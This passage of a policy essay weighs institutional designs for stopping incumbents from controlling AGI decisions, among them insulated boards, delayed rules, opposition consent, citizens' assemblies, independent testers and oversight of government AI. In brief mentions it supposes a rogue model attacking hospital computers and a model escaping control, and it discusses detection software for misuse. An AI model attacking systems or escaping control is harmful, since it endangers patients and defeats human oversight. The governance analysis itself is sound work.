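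Members also owe something to whoever appointed them. If a president names every member, the incumbent's conflict of interest carries over to the board. Dividing the appointments between the parties does not help when incumbents in both want the same thing.

Finally, an institution may try to preserve or extend its own power, even if none of its members gains personally. Vermeule mentions courts in several US states that ordered legislatures to give them specific sums, on the grounds that judicial independence required it. India's supreme court ruled that the government must appoint the court's most senior judge as chief justice, although the constitution contained no such rule. The judges may have been right that politicians would otherwise abuse these powers. An AGI board could make the same argument for a larger budget, wider jurisdiction and a say in choosing its successors.

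A redistricting commission faces all these dangers too, but they are limited because the commission finishes its work. Suppose a company or party has a 3 percent chance of capturing an insulated body in any year the body is active. Over twenty years, the chance of capture is about 6 percent for a commission that works one year in each decade and about 46 percent for a permanent board. The damage from a captured board may also last longer, because its members could help choose their replacements, while a new set of commissioners draws the next map.

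An AGI board might also control access to the most capable systems in the country. Its members could use them to predict what legislators would do, write persuasive defenses of the board, or find weaknesses in a law meant to restrain it. They would also have information about the models that outsiders were not allowed to see. Companies and agencies that needed the board's approval every month would hesitate to criticize it.

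Entrenchment by such a board would in one respect be harder to undo than entrenchment by politicians, because even badly biased elections happen on schedule. In November 2026, voters removed a House majority that new maps were supposed to protect. They would have no scheduled chance to remove a board. If it had seven members with staggered fourteen-year terms, as the Federal Reserve does, one seat would open every two years. A new president might need nearly two full terms to replace four of the seven, unless some left early.

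An insulated board has no voters behind it and normally no police or army. Congress can cut its budget or abolish it by ordinary law, unless the constitution protects it. By contrast, a president who has used AI to escape elections commands the people who would have to enforce any ruling against him. A board that can only refuse requests has few ways to entrench itself, however long its members stay, but one that runs an AGI system could become as hard to remove as the incumbents it was meant to restrain, and would have a weaker claim to its power.

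### Independent agencies in practice

Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, tested whether strong legal protections work in the federal government. They used surveys from 2014, under President Obama, and 2020, under President Trump, with responses from 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. The independent agencies in the study were multimember commissions outside the regular departments, with some combination of fixed or staggered terms, party balance and protection from dismissal.

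The researchers measured expertise by asking officials to rate the workforces of other agencies they dealt with, because people may overrate their own. They adjusted the 15,163 ratings for differences in how harshly people graded. The resulting scale runs from about −2.5 to 2.2. Respondents also rated how much influence various groups had over policy in their own agency, from 0 for none to 4 for a great deal.

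| Average rating | Executive agencies, 2014 | Independent agencies, 2014 | Executive agencies, 2020 | Independent agencies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of the workforce | −0.02 | −0.45 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| White House influence | 2.93 | 1.82 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
| Influence of congressional committees | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.66 |

Independent agencies had less skilled workforces than ordinary executive agencies in 2014. They had a small lead in 2020, but it was not statistically significant, and six of their lowest scorers from 2014 were missing from the 2020 survey. In 2014, major commissions such as the Federal Reserve scored much higher than obscure ones, but no higher on average than the executive agencies.

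Devins and Lewis doubt that the figures for White House influence support insulation, because political appointees had as much influence in independent agencies as in executive ones, about 3.1 on the same scale. In the largest commissions the figure was about 3.4. They conclude that presidents get their way mainly by choosing the commissioners, so staff notice few direct orders. The Senate can also interfere by refusing to confirm nominees, which has left some commissions without enough members to act.

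Independence did not make policy much more stable either. In 2020, executives at major commissions reported about as much change in their agency's agenda after the last presidential election as executives elsewhere did. Smaller commissions changed less, which Devins and Lewis link to the parties' low interest in their work. They say the White House and Congress mostly forget these agencies.

Only 24 percent of the officials contacted for the study took part in 2014 and 11 percent in 2020, and their answers are impressions. Nobody can observe how the Federal Reserve would have performed as an ordinary department. The surveys also took place in the sixth year of one presidency and the fourth year of another, when the president had had time to fill many seats. Earlier surveys might have found more independence, as Devins and Lewis partly acknowledge. Also, an influential appointee is not necessarily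 doing what the president wants.

Still, their results weigh against an AGI board of the usual federal kind. Both parties would care about its decisions, so it would probably resemble the Federal Communications Commission, which, after Trump replaced Obama, reversed its position on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Supreme Court had also begun to narrow the legal protection for agency heads before the study appeared. Devins and Lewis recommend that Congress stop using the independent design for new programs, though they would not abolish the major commissions that already have it.

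The influence they describe works through appointments, so their evidence does not count against insulated bodies whose members politicians do not appoint, such as Michigan's redistricting commission. Protecting the members of an AGI body from dismissal therefore achieves little if the incumbent chose them.

### How much harm self-dealing does

If politicians do little damage when they judge their own case, there is less reason to stop them. Persily makes this argument about districts that protect incumbents. In 2002 he found high turnover in state legislatures and the House of Representatives, and frequent changes in which party controlled a state chamber. House members also won re-election at about the same rate as senators, who run statewide and so have no districts that could be redrawn to protect them. Persily concluded that, whatever harm these maps do, they do not entrench legislatures,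 and he saw some benefits in them for representation and governance.

*Incumbent Protection in Legislative Redistricting* (Wecht and Graham, 2023) is more pessimistic. It reports that the House re-election rate very rarely falls below 90 percent and that 95 percent of state legislators won re-election in 2020. But high re-election rates can coexist with high turnover. If 10 of 100 members retire at each election and 5 of the remaining 90 lose, the re-election rate is 94 percent, yet 15 seats get a new member. At that rate, fewer than half of the original members would be left after five elections. This turnover does not prove that voters are in control, however, because most of the departing members retired.

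Redistricting may not help most incumbents. Good Authority quotes a paper by John Friedman and Richard Holden, who found that changes in redistricting had made House members less likely to win re-election, all else equal. A party's gains can also fade. *Political Control Over Redistricting* (2021) estimated that when Republicans could pass a map alone, their share of a state's House seats rose by 4.7 percentage points at the next election. The gain was no longer statistically significant when averaged over the next three elections and five decades of data.

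More recent evidence is less comforting. In the same study, the gain at the next election was 9.1 points for the last two decades. In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Kenny and colleagues (2025) compared real maps with simulated ones to separate the effect of district lines from that of where people live, and found that both had reduced competition since 2010. Persily's article is still a useful warning against blaming every safe seat on gerrymandering, but his evidence comes from a time when gerrymandering did less damage.

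In *What, If Anything, Is Wrong with Gerrymandering?*, the philosopher Kolodny (2019) finds most of the usual complaints about gerrymandering weak. One complaint is that politicians in safe seats need not respond to voters. But neither must members who cannot run again, and few people think this makes term limits undemocratic. Another is that a biased map violates majority rule. Kolodny replies that no rule favors either party by name. The map gives "a kind of lagged advantage to the winners of earlier elections", which the other side would have had if it had won.

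Kolodny thinks partisan gerrymandering may still be wrong when one side doesn't know what tactics to expect. In one example, the law allows an election on the first or second of the month, and it has always been on the second. The commissioner, who belongs to the Fête Party, holds it on the first and tells only his own party. Supporters of the rival Fiesta Party can fairly complain, although neither date is more democratic than the other. Kolodny suggests that Democrats had a similar complaint after 2010, when Republicans targeted state elections to gerrymander on a scale their opponents had not expected. If everyone came to expect such tactics, this complaint would disappear.

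Kolodny is much harder on maps that protect incumbents, the kind Persily defends. In an extreme case, a legislator who could lower the share of votes needed for re-election whenever the polls looked bad would in effect hold office for life. Kolodny also considers it corrupt to use an office for reasons that do not serve its purpose. A legislator who draws a map to help the party may sincerely believe that its policies are best for the country, but one who helps the other party's incumbents in exchange for a safe seat cannot offer that justification.

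These doubts matter less for AGI than for district maps. An advantage for past winners is tolerable as long as later elections can transfer it to someone else, but AI that helped a government watch or silence its opponents might prevent that. Kolodny's complaint about hidden rules would also be stronger for AGI. Anyone can look at a published district map, but an opposition party might never discover that the government was using AI to plan its own campaign. Persily and Kolodny do weaken the argument's use of redistricting as proof that self-dealing must be disastrous.

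### Nobody to blame in an emergency

When the Trump administration cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, voters knew whom to blame if they disagreed. If an insulated board had given the order, the president could have said it wasn't his decision, and voters could not have voted out the board's members. Some politicians might like this arrangement because they would not have to choose between angering an industry and risking a disaster.

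The problem is worst when a decision is urgent. Suppose a model is breaking into hospital computers and only the board can order a shutdown. The board's members hesitate for a day, and patients die. Voters cannot dismiss the members, and a president who had no power to act has a good excuse. Secure jobs would also have given the members less reason to hurry, an example of the lost energy Vermeule describes.

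Hamilton used a related argument to defend the president's power to pardon traitors. He argued that a well-timed pardon might end a rebellion, while calling the legislature together could waste the chance. "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal," he wrote. Edmund Randolph had objected at the Convention that the president might be one of the traitors. James Wilson answered that a guilty president could be impeached and prosecuted. The delegates left the power with the president and relied on the threat of later punishment to discourage abuse.

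The same approach would suit many AI emergencies. An elected official could order the shutdown at once and answer for it afterwards, while an insulated body kept control of slower decisions such as the parties' access to government AI. But a president who fears blame may shut down too much, because voters notice an attack on a hospital more easily than a cure delayed by an official's excessive caution.

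Officials may also be tempted to fake an emergency. A president trailing in the polls could declare a model dangerous a week before the election because the opposition's campaign relied on it. A penalty months later would not make up for the campaigning the opposition lost, and a president who won might never face one. If an order affects a campaign, someone with no stake in the election would have to review the evidence within days, while the official who gave the order remained answerable for it.

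## Ways to separate officeholders from decisions they would gain from

The United States usually insulates regulators from elections by letting the president dismiss their heads only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that protection for nearly every agency that enforces the law, so keeping American officeholders from controlling AGI decisions now requires a different design.

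### The legal limit in the United States

In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. A statute let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these. He told them that keeping them on did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the commissioners' protection.

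Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use that power are the president's deputies, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He added that this lets voters know whom to blame when officials use their power badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution does not specifically address the removal of such officials.

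The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court, and Roberts counted all of this as executive power. An AI agency that could refuse to license a model or fine a company for releasing one would have the same kind of power, so the president could fire its heads at will. The ruling therefore defeats the popular proposal for an independent agency to license AI. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) recalls that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted such an "independent oversight body" and that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

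On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. The majority relied on early American history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The First Congress had set up a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and the majority took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. A president therefore still needs cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor, and merely wanting a "more congenial" one is not sufficient, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains.

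AI has no comparable history. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) concludes that an AI regulator would fall outside the exception, though he argues that AI needs an expert agency free of political control. Congress could not solve the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because the Court has said that Congress may not assign the bank regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, 2026).

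Under the Supreme Court's opinion, Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore have leaders whom the president could not dismiss, provided it could not give orders. The Court also postponed the question of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure under the Constitution, so they could still review government surveillance.

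The ruling interprets the US Constitution, so it does not bind other countries. Even in the United States, it affects only one way of dealing with a conflict of interest. Here are seven others.

| Design | How it reduces the conflict | Control voters keep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment and recusal | Officials give up the asset or the decision | Full | Nobody can sell an interest in re-election |
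| Delayed rules | Officials cannot be sure who will benefit | Full, after a wait | The problem may not wait |
| Opposition consent | The party that would lose can refuse | Shared between the parties | Both parties may gain, or nothing may pass |
| Advisory commission | Outsiders draft the rules | Legislators or voters decide | Legislators may reject its advice |
| Citizens' assembly | The members hold no office | Strong if a referendum follows | Officials may set the terms of the vote |
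| Independent testers | Officials do not produce the evidence | Elected officials decide what to do about it | Testers may try to please whoever pays them |
| Oversight of government AI | Other branches can see what officials did | Full, with better information | Overseers may lack access or motivation |

### Disclosure, divestment and recusal

Senior US officials must publish their financial holdings, but disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place. It relies on journalists and voters to react, so it helps only where the electoral check already works. An official can remove the conflict by selling the asset (divestment), or keep the asset and stay out of the decision (recusal).

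Federal criminal law already requires most executive officials to stay out of matters that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. The president and vice president are exempt. A law that made them sell any shares in AI companies would close the most obvious gap, although their adult children could still invest.

Recusal works only if someone without the same stake can take over. When one senator steps aside, 99 others can still vote, but a president who steps aside leaves the decision to the vice president or a cabinet member, who wants the same party to win the next election. If every legislator with an electoral stake in a district map had to withdraw, nobody would be left to vote on it.

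### Rules that take effect after the next election

Members of Congress set their own pay, but since 1992 the Constitution has delayed any change until after the next House election. A House member who votes for a raise has to win reelection before receiving it.

Cox (2006), in *Designing Redistricting Institutions*, proposes a similar delay for district maps. Legislators would still draw a map after each census, but it would not take effect until a few elections later. They would not know how people will vote by then or who the candidates will be. Legislators also care less about a distant advantage than an immediate one, so the delay may weaken both their ability and their desire to manipulate the map.

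Cox compares this with a ban on mid-decade redistricting, which also forces legislators to predict far ahead. Suppose Democrats control a state with ten districts and want to take three seats from Republicans. Under the ban, they could draw a map to win those seats at the next election, then count on incumbency to help hold them as voters' loyalties changed. With a delayed map, even the first election would be hard to predict, and the party would have no new incumbents to help it keep the seats.

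The same idea could apply to rules about AI. Suppose that a rule lets the government's AI assistant credit the president by name for new benefits, and that this is worth 4 units to whichever party holds the presidency and costs the other party 4. If the rule starts at once, the governing party gains 4. If the rule starts after the next election, which that party has a probability *p* of winning, its expected gain is

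4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 4(2*p* − 1).

In an even race, the expected gain is zero. A party with a 70 percent chance of winning expects to gain 1.6, and one with a 90 percent chance expects 3.2. Delay therefore protects well when elections are close, but poorly against a party that has already made itself hard to remove. It also does little about a rule that helps the same party whoever governs, such as one requiring the assistant to use figures from a think tank friendly to that party.

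Cox acknowledges that legislators who can't profit from a decision may lose interest in making it. This matters less for redistricting, because the courts require regular redrawing. No court requires Congress to write rules for AI, so a compulsory delay might mean that no rule is written. A delayed rule could also be out of date before it took effect. And delay is useless in an emergency. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, for example, lasted only 18 days.

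Delay is better suited to lasting rules, such as whether agencies may use AI in election campaigns. But a delay imposed by ordinary law would offer limited protection, because the majority could repeal it. Congress cannot repeal the delay on changes to its own pay, because the Constitution requires it.

### Consent from the other party

A legislature could require AI rules that affect elections to pass by a supermajority large enough that the governing party would need some of the opposition's votes. Cox expects a supermajority requirement for redistricting to prevent many partisan gerrymanders but to make maps that protect both parties' incumbents more likely. California's 2001 map was a deal that protected incumbents of both parties.

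After *Slaughter*, Congress could also require bipartisan consent within an agency that the president controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that most federal commissions give the president's party a bare majority of seats, so a commission would need the other party's agreement if its decisions required more than a bare majority of votes. Congress could also set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for the commission to act.

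The president could still fire the opposition's members, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission would then lack the votes to act. This restrains the president only if agencies need the commission's approval. For example, if agencies must get approval before they use AI to monitor political groups, the firings would prevent the monitoring from starting. If agencies may go ahead unless the commission objects, the firings would leave it unable to stop them.

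The law should therefore require advance approval for uses of AI that would tempt an incumbent. The same voting rule would be dangerous for a commission that had to shut down a rogue model. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may leave an agency slow or unable to act.

Cox mentions another way to use the parties' rivalry, in which one side divides and the other chooses. This is hard with districts, because a state has countless possible maps and districts differ in so many ways. It might work better for access to AI. The government could divide political parties' time on a state-owned AGI system into two packages and let the opposition pick first, which would give the government a reason to make the packages equally good. Smaller parties would need a separate arrangement.

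### An advisory commission that can force a vote

The legal scholar Elmendorf (2005), in *Representation Reinforcement Through Advisory Commissions*, looked for a way to restrain self-interested legislators without letting anyone overrule them. He was responding to two common criticisms of courts and commissions that control election law: that they lack democratic legitimacy, and that a faction that captures one can rewrite the rules in its own favor.

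Elmendorf's permanent commission would investigate problems and draft bills to fix them. The legislature would have to vote on each bill without amending it, or voters could decide where the law provides for referendums. Normally, leaders who dislike a bill can avoid scheduling a vote, so no legislator has to oppose it publicly. Legislators can also weaken a bill by amending it. If the commission proposed banning the use of government AI in campaigns, the majority could add a broad exception for "public information" and still take credit for the ban. Elmendorf's procedure would force each legislator to accept or reject the original text.

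The commission's power would depend on whether voters punished legislators who rejected its bills. Elmendorf considers this an advantage, because it gives the commission a reason to pursue what the public wants. Voters could also ignore a commission that politicians had captured, whereas they would have to live with a captured regulator's decisions.

Wang and Sippy found that legislatures often undid the work of redistricting commissions that could only advise, which counts against the idea. But Iowa has had much better results with a procedure close to Elmendorf's. Nonpartisan legislative staff draw the state's districts, and legislators must vote on the first two proposals without substantive amendments. They may amend a third, but since the system began in the early 1980s they have always adopted one of the staff's maps.

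Congress might be harder to embarrass. Aarslew's experiments suggest that few voters abandon their party over gerrymandering, and a dispute about AI rules could be even less visible. The United States also has no national referendum that voters could use if Congress refused to act. Each house of Congress sets its own procedures, so a majority could waive the requirement to hold a vote.

Elmendorf's design has a legal advantage after *Slaughter*. A commission that only drafted bills for Congress would be helping with legislative work, so Congress could probably protect the commissioners from removal by the president. Such a commission would be most useful for general rules, such as a ban on using government AI in campaigns, because someone else would have to apply them to particular cases.

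### Citizens' assemblies

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked randomly chosen citizens to consider a new voting system, after two elections in which parties' shares of seats differed widely from their shares of votes. In 1996 the party that came second in votes won a majority of seats, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with less than 58 percent of the vote.

The assembly had 160 members and a chair. Its organizers drew a man and a woman from each district and added two Indigenous members. Politicians could not serve. The members spent most of the year studying voting systems, holding public hearings and debating the options. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

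The proposal went to a referendum in May 2005. Almost 58 percent of voters supported it, including majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. It still failed because the province had required 60 percent. On the same day, the Liberals kept their majority in the legislature with about 46 percent of the vote.

The assembly kept incumbents from drafting the proposal, but they still decided how much support it would need. The government that set this threshold had won nearly every seat under the old system, so it had a conflict of interest here too, even though there are respectable reasons to require broad agreement before changing a voting system. An assembly on AI would need a voting threshold that incumbents had not set alone.

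In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent supported the same system, so the threshold doesn't fully explain its failure. The assembly's members had months to study the issue and other voters did not, so a recommendation that persuades an assembly may not keep public support.

An assembly would be well suited to choosing a neutrality standard for a government AI assistant, because that decision can wait a year. Companies and parties would have less time to win over its members than they would with Elmendorf's permanent commission, because the assembly would disband when it finished. But it then could not object if the government later ignored the standard.

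### Independent testers

An official may be able to help a friendly AI company just by hiding or exaggerating the results of a safety test. Independent testers would make that harder and still leave the final decision to elected officials.

Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, argues for completely separating the job of measuring AI risk from the job of deciding what to do about it. He thinks legal protection never made commissioners truly independent, because they still faced rewards for pleasing a president and risks for defying one. Under his proposal, accredited private testers would measure AI models against risk thresholds set by Congress or regulators. They would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed), the government office that assesses new models. Elected and accountable institutions would decide how safe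 models must be, and when to fine a company or make it stop.

Freedman's proposal keeps the question of how dangerous a model is separate from the decision about how much danger to accept. He has a stake in it because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that develops and promotes policies for governing AI. He cites the agreement of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that the argument over independent testing is nearly settled. But companies might also like the idea because they expect some influence over who tests them.

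A larger problem is that the government center has little protection from the White House. If testers sent their results only there, the administration could withhold them. Freedman wants no single office to control the facts, so the testers would have to publish their findings themselves or send them to Congress and the states at the same time.

Facts are also hard to separate from values, because someone has to decide which dangers to test for and how many false alarms to tolerate. Testing whether a model would help with biological weapons doesn't show whether it favors the governing party. If the administration alone chose the tests, it could leave out dangers it preferred not to know about.

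Wilf-Townsend makes a more modest case for outside testers as a partial buffer between the president and AI companies. Freedman expects testers to be safe because they earn credibility. Wilf-Townsend would also give them some formal protection, such as long contracts or licenses that the government could end only through a set process. Officials could then interfere when a license came up for review, but could not direct the testers' daily work.

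Wilf-Townsend does not want completely independent testers, because the public needs some control over such an important industry. Courts may also limit how much government power private bodies can hold. He argues that a buffer would help supporters of strict rules as well as their opponents, since a president who can punish one AI company can also do favors for another. But the buffer would not have stopped the June order against Anthropic's models, because Wilf-Townsend would leave national security reviews with the government. Independent testers could at least have told the public whether the government's worries were plausible.

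Outside testers can have their own conflict of interest, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Wilf-Townsend reports that Esther Duflo, an economist, and her co-authors found that auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored their work more closely. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and pollution fell.

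The researchers made these changes together, so the comparison does not show how much each one contributed. Inspecting a chimney is also simpler than judging whether an AI model could escape control. But the result is still a reason not to let AI companies pick their own auditors.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state with such a requirement. The audits begin in 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must see the developer's unredacted safety documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Only the state's attorney general,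 an elected official, can sue over violations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. If an audit earns a firm $1 million in profit, and a harsh report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90 to 50 percent, the harsh report costs the firm $400,000 in expected profit, even though this year's fee is the same. Assigning auditors at random would remove this incentive to be lenient.

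Connecticut is trying a version in which the state approves the testers. The state enacted a broad AI law in May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. A bill summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) says the law sets up a pilot program in which up to five approved organizations will check compliance with the state's AI and privacy laws. Researchers must then evaluate the program and make recommendations. The program starts in July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, so it has no results yet. State approval could exclude bad testers, but approved testers would still be tempted to please their clients unless the state also controlled who tested whom and how the testers were paid.

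### Oversight of the government's own AI

The Illinois law covers what companies do, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Its auditors are therefore unlikely to find out if an agency uses a safe model against the president's opponents.

Forethought proposes several ways for Congress and the courts to find out how agencies use AI. It would require agencies to log their use of AI, and it would make the logs federal records, which officials may not destroy as they please. It would also let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress and give the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit AI in those agencies.

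That office is well suited to the job after *Slaughter* because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. It can investigate and report but cannot give an agency orders, so elected officials would have to act on its findings. A majority loyal to the president might not want to, so the opposition would need its own right to see the reports.

Peterson's model of political turnover implies that agency staff should not be able to test their requests against any software that alerts overseers to suspicious uses of AI. The overseers should therefore run the software themselves and keep its exact criteria from the agencies.

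Forethought would also build limits into government AI systems. These systems could be trained to obey the law and not only their instructions, or at least to refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order. For autonomous weapons, it suggests capping how much force one person can command and requiring several people to approve the weapons' use. These limits would partly replace the check provided by soldiers who might refuse an order, as some South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Only a Defense Department directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

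Somebody still has to decide which laws the systems must follow and what they should do when the law is unclear. Forethought treats these as open questions. If the president's staff answered them alone, the conflict of interest would return, because they could teach the systems that doubtful orders were lawful. Congress could require the opposition's agreement to the general instructions and let courts settle disputes about their meaning. But if the instructions were strict, the systems might refuse lawful orders or slow down urgent work.

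Congress passes few laws, but it has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought considers these the best place to add such rules. It also wants someone to prepare a plan now for any government-led AGI project, because officials in a crisis tend to use a plan that already exists. The plan could include a board with members from several institutions, outside audits and an expiry date. Writing it early has the same advantage as Cox's delayed maps, because nobody yet knows which party would control the project.

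### Matching the design to the conflict

Divestment is the obvious remedy when an official could profit personally from an AI decision. It is inexpensive and leaves the decision with the voters' representatives. If the temptation comes from the government's own stake in an AI company, testers who publish their results directly would help more.

The opposition's consent is most useful when the governing party could gain an advantage over it, for example by giving itself better access to government AI. If incumbents in both parties would gain, someone outside the legislature has to start the reform. For example, if both parties wanted an AI tool that only sitting legislators could use to answer voters' letters, neither would object. A citizens' assembly might, and in a state with ballot initiatives, voters could ban the tool. Delaying the tool until after the next election would help less,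 because most incumbents expect to win again.

A court that can work in secret is still needed to review the targets of surveillance, although a referendum or an advisory commission could help set the general limits.

Combining designs can address more than one conflict of interest, but some designs add veto points. If a good AI rule needs approval from a commission, a citizens' assembly, the legislature and the voters, and each independently approves it 80 percent of the time, all four will approve it only about 41 percent of the time. Incumbents who benefit from having no rule would then win more often than not. Divestment, published tests and logs add no veto points, so a government could adopt them all at once.
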